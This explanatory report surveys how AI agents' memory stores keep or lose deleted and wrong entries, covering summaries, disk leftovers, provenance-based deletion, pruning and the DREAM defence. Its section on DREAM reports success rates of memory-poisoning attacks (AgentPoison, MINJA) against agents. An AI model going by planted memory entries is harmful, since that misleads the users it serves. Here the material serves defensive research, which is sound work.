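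In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a deleted fact comes back. They gave an agent's store a record of an invented secret, such as a private code, and a summary that repeated it, then deleted only the record. When asked once for the secret, Qwen2.5-7B gave it in 68% of 200 cases, and in none of the matched cases where the store had never held it. The summary copied the records word for word, whereas a real one might have left the secret out. In a quarter of the cases, the records held the secret only in separate parts, and the model recovered none of these secrets.

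A fact can still be recovered when no complete copy remains. In another test, separate records held the three parts of a code and a rule for joining them, and three models rebuilt the exact code in 62–99% of cases. An agent could likewise work out Room 204 from separate notes, like the earlier ones about the new wing.

An agent can then make the problem worse by saving its answer. After Qwen2.5-7B had recovered a code, Saleh and colleagues either let it store the code again or stopped it from doing so. In a new session, the model gave the code in all 76 cases when it had stored the code again, and in 64 of 76 when it hadn't. The other two models showed no consistent effect. A filter that rejected exact repeats of the deleted secret stopped the agent from storing it again but did not affect the summary.

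### What stays in the files

Deleted text can remain on the disk. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (*Forget the Lineage*, 2026) planted 35 secrets in conversations, deleted the messages in the ordinary way and searched the raw files. All 35 secrets were still there, because the database marked the space as free without wiping it.

Vector indexes have a similar weakness. A common type, HNSW, links each embedding to its neighbours and searches by following the links. Removing an embedding would break some of those paths, so the software often only marks it as deleted and leaves it out of the results. Ameur and colleagues removed the marks and used the recovered embeddings to identify 26 of the 35 secrets, each from among 100 similar sentences.

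These leftovers are a danger if someone steals the files, but an ordinary search doesn't return them, so they won't lead Dana's colleague to Room 204. They could undo a correction if someone restored a backup or rebuilt the index from old data.

Deleting an entry from Mem0 doesn't remove every copy of its content. Release 2.2.1 keeps the raw messages in a second database and shows the last ten to the model when it extracts new facts. If one of those messages contains the wrong room, the model could store that room again just after the system deleted it. Mem0 also copies the text of each deleted entry into a history table, which is useful for checking what happened but a problem for anyone who wanted the text gone.

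### Finding everything that came from the mistake

Ameur and colleagues also measured how far information spreads when a model writes the memory. Qwen2.5-7B turned ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets into summaries and facts. It copied 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one summary or fact. Even after the researchers made the original messages permanently unreadable, someone with all the files could still learn something about 67 of the secrets from what the model had written.

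When a model writes an entry, the Linera system counts everything in the model's context as a parent of that entry. It encrypts each entry with a key that depends on its parents' keys. Destroying the key to one message therefore makes everything derived from it unreadable, without the system having to find the derived entries first. With Linera, none of the 71 secrets could be recovered.

But Linera also removes entries unrelated to the mistake if the message was in the model's context when it wrote them. In a run with a smaller model, which wrote 967 entries from five conversations, forgetting one message removed 58 entries on average. A narrower rule, which counts only the three most similar texts as parents, removed 2.5. With the larger model, however, that rule left the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets readable.

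The loss depends mostly on how much text the model sees at once. If an entry comes from f messages and the system forgets a random share p of all messages, the entry survives with probability

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are forgotten, an entry written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one written from 180 has a 16% chance. In the test, forgetting 1% of messages removed 3.8% of the entries when the model worked through four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries.

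Rebuilding the lost entries from the surviving messages repaired the damage. For the whole-session summaries, the average answer score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 27.8 to 13.8 when entries were lost and returned to 27.9 after rebuilding. An agent that keeps its source messages can therefore recover from deleting too much by writing the summaries again.

Other systems follow the same links without encryption. DeLLM, from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), sits between the user and the model and deletes a message along with everything derived from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) first withdraws all derived entries, then puts back only replacements that have passed a check and whose sources are already repaired. This order keeps the agent from using the old summary during the repair. When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary that depended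 on the deleted record, no secret reappeared.

That result relied on a complete record of which entries each summary used. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a system that condenses its notes without keeping sources has already lost the links it would need. The best remaining option is then to search for every entry about the same subject, which has the matching problems described earlier.

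Even with complete links, the error can return from a second source. Next week the assistant could open the invitation still in Dana's calendar and misread it again, so the store should keep Dana's correction after the wrong entries are gone.

### Which ways of forgetting can recognise a mistake

Most systems delete entries for other reasons, such as saving space. The table compares four approaches.

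| Method | What decides | Can it tell a wrong entry from an old but true one? |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction by age or disuse | When the agent wrote or last used the entry | No |
| Pruning by usefulness | How often tasks went well when the agent had the entry | Only if the mistake causes failures that the agent notices |
| Targeted deletion | Someone has identified the entry as wrong | Yes, if they are right |
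| Rebuilding from raw records | What a model concludes from the records now | Only if the records contain the correction or better evidence |

Removing the oldest entries would delete Monday's mistake before Thursday's correction, but it would also delete an allergy that Dana mentioned once, a year ago. It would keep any copy of the mistake that the assistant wrote after the correction. Removing unused entries can be worse, because a wrong entry that the agent uses every day outlasts a correction that no search returns. Some systems reduce the detail of old entries instead of deleting them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ScrapMem, which stores memories as scrapbook pages and gradually lowers the resolution of older ones, whether or not they are true.

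Pruning by usefulness sounds more promising. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a version of a method called AutoRefine, which scores each stored rule as

(successes / uses) × log(1 + uses)

and regularly deletes the lowest-scoring 20% of rules that the agent has used at least three times. Consider the rule "Always book rooms by email", which the assistant wrote after the booking tool was briefly overloaded. If it has used the rule 20 times and got a room each time, the rule scores 3.04. A correct rule with two successes in three uses scores 0.92, so the system would delete the correct one first.

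AutoRefine did better than a store of unpruned rules in two of nine settings, worse in six and the same in one. It also differed in how it searched for and wrote rules, so pruning may not explain these results.

### An experiment that erased a false belief

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested targeted deletion. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours without giving them a task. The agents could pick up, place and throw objects. Their context was cleared every hour, so they relied on two files, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

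Agent 7 wrote that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. This was false. The researchers erased every mention of the belief from both files and compared the edited agent with the original over five one-hour attempts at each of four tasks. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

Other results also suggest that bad notes can be worse than none. Two of the 13 experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any tower built by agents that started with empty files.

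Erasing true knowledge instead hurt performance on the task that needed it. Agent 2 knew that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without its notes on this, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its other scores stayed the same. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, Agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But the same deletion helped it get more objects up there in a different task, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them. A better score after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the deleted entry was false.

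The tower result is good evidence that a written belief was holding the agent back, because nothing else differed between the two versions. But it concerns one false belief in one agent. The researchers had built the island, so they knew which belief was wrong, and they erased all its mentions at once. They didn't test whether removing one mention would have been enough, or whether the agent would eventually have written the belief down again.

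### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues avoid having to find wrong rules by not storing rules. For each task, their design, Anti-Persistence, records the agent's actions, what it observed and whether it succeeded. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves records of similar ones, usually up to five. It then either shows them to the agent directly or has a model turn them into advice. The advice can be a pattern to copy, a plan, or a list of mistakes to avoid, and the system chooses which kind to use based on past results. It discards the advice when the task ends.

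The researchers compared this with three other kinds of memory, using three open models in a simulated household, online shop and science lab. The table shows the average success rate over the nine combinations of model and environment.

| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Task records and rules | 49.3% |
| Task records only, shown as they are | 53.5% |
| Task records only, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

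Discarding the advice after each task worked better than storing it for later tasks in all four comparisons. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% when the advice was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

Wrong rules may not explain the whole gain. In the online shop, having GPT-5.5 review each new rule before saving it raised the success rate of a rules-only store from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even rules that look sound can apparently hurt performance, perhaps because they were written for other tasks.

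A mistake can also return through the records of past tasks. If temporary advice leads the assistant to book a room by email, a model may later draw the same rule from the record of that booking. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. In most of the settings they checked, rules descended from a rule that looked harmful were more likely to look harmful too. But they judged harm by whether tasks went worse when the agent had the rule, and the agent may have retrieved those rules more often on harder tasks.

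For Dana's assistant, a rebuild would start from the invitation and her message, and the model would probably choose Room 310. That is less certain if the model also reads the assistant's own notes about the agenda and the coffee, which repeat the mistake.

### Lowering the weight of suspicious entries

A method called DREAM, from October 2026, tries to repair a store without knowing which entries are wrong. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, designed it for planted entries. It multiplies each entry's similarity to the question by a weight w between 0 and 1, and repeatedly adjusts the weights:

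1. It adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding and scores how well the embedding withstands it. The score combines the noisy version's similarity to the original with how much closer it is to the original than to the average of the whole store.
2. It flags an entry if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean.
3. It raises a suspicion score s, between 0 and 1, for flagged entries and halves it for the others.
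4. It reduces the weight to w × e^(−λ), where λ = λ₀(1 + ks)(1 − c). Here c, also between 0 and 1, measures how useful the entry has been in past tasks, and λ₀ and k are settings. An entry that isn't flagged and has c above 0.5 regains weight instead.

With λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10, a flagged entry with s = 0.5 and no history of usefulness (c = 0) drops from a weight of 1 to 0.09 in one round. If the same entry has a strong history of usefulness (c = 0.9), its weight drops only to 0.79.

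The table shows results with GPT-5.4-mini against AgentPoison. Two of the tasks use hospital records and the third has general questions.

| Task | Attack succeeds, no defence | Attack succeeds, DREAM | Normal tasks correct, no defence | Normal tasks correct, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (eICU) | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 100% | 0% | 54.6% | 62.3% |
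| General questions | 60% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |

DREAM also worked well against the MINJA attack on hospital records. On general questions, it cut MINJA's success rate from 90.8% to 12.0%, while a model that checked the retrieved entries cut it to zero.

Accuracy on normal tasks rose with DREAM, which suggests that it removed little useful memory. But the comparison was with a poisoned store, so the benefit of removing the attack could have offset some loss. Some loss is likely under the flagging rule because, if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 21% of entries fall below the threshold in each round, even if nobody has planted anything.

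The results also depend heavily on the settings, and the table uses the ones that gave the highest accuracy. On the eICU records, raising λ₀ from 0.4 to 0.7 let the attack succeed 98.9% of the time. On general questions, raising λ₀ from 0.2 to 0.6 cut accuracy from 61.2% to 31.2%. With a different search model, accuracy on general questions was 36.5%, compared with 50.5% for a simple text classifier used as a defence.

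Liu and colleagues did not test honest mistakes, and DREAM would probably miss them. A sentence has nearly the same embedding whether it says "Room 204" or "Room 310", so the noise test has little basis for separating the two versions. The usefulness score could even favour the mistake, because an old entry regains weight if the agent has often used it with apparent success. A new correction with no such history loses about a third of its weight each round, unless the system gives new entries a high initial c.

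### Removing an entry without losing the history

Deleting a wrong entry completely also destroys evidence. If the assistant sent a visitor to Room 204, Dana may want to know why, and tianpan.co notes that the reason can't be traced without the old entry. The history is also needed if the correction turns out to be wrong.

A privacy request is different, because the person wants the information gone. Linera is designed for that and deliberately makes recovery impossible. For an ordinary mistake, it is usually better to remove the entry from everything the agent reads and keep it in a separate archive, with the date and the reason. Kumiho, another system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, works roughly like this. It never changes old versions, labels which version is active, and leaves the others out of searches unless someone asks for them.

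The separation has to cover every route by which the entry can reach the agent, including background jobs that rewrite the store from old transcripts. One route stayed open for Agent 10, one of Cloos and colleagues' agents. It logged that it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles, then noticed that 50 cycles had taken only 2.4 seconds. That is about 0.05 seconds per cycle, too short for a throw to come down, so most of its catches had not been real. The agent rewrote its knowledge file and added a log entry cancelling the old claim, but it left the original in the log, as its instructions required. The program loaded a one-line summary of every log entry at the start of each session, so the agent would still see the false claim, with its correction further down the list.
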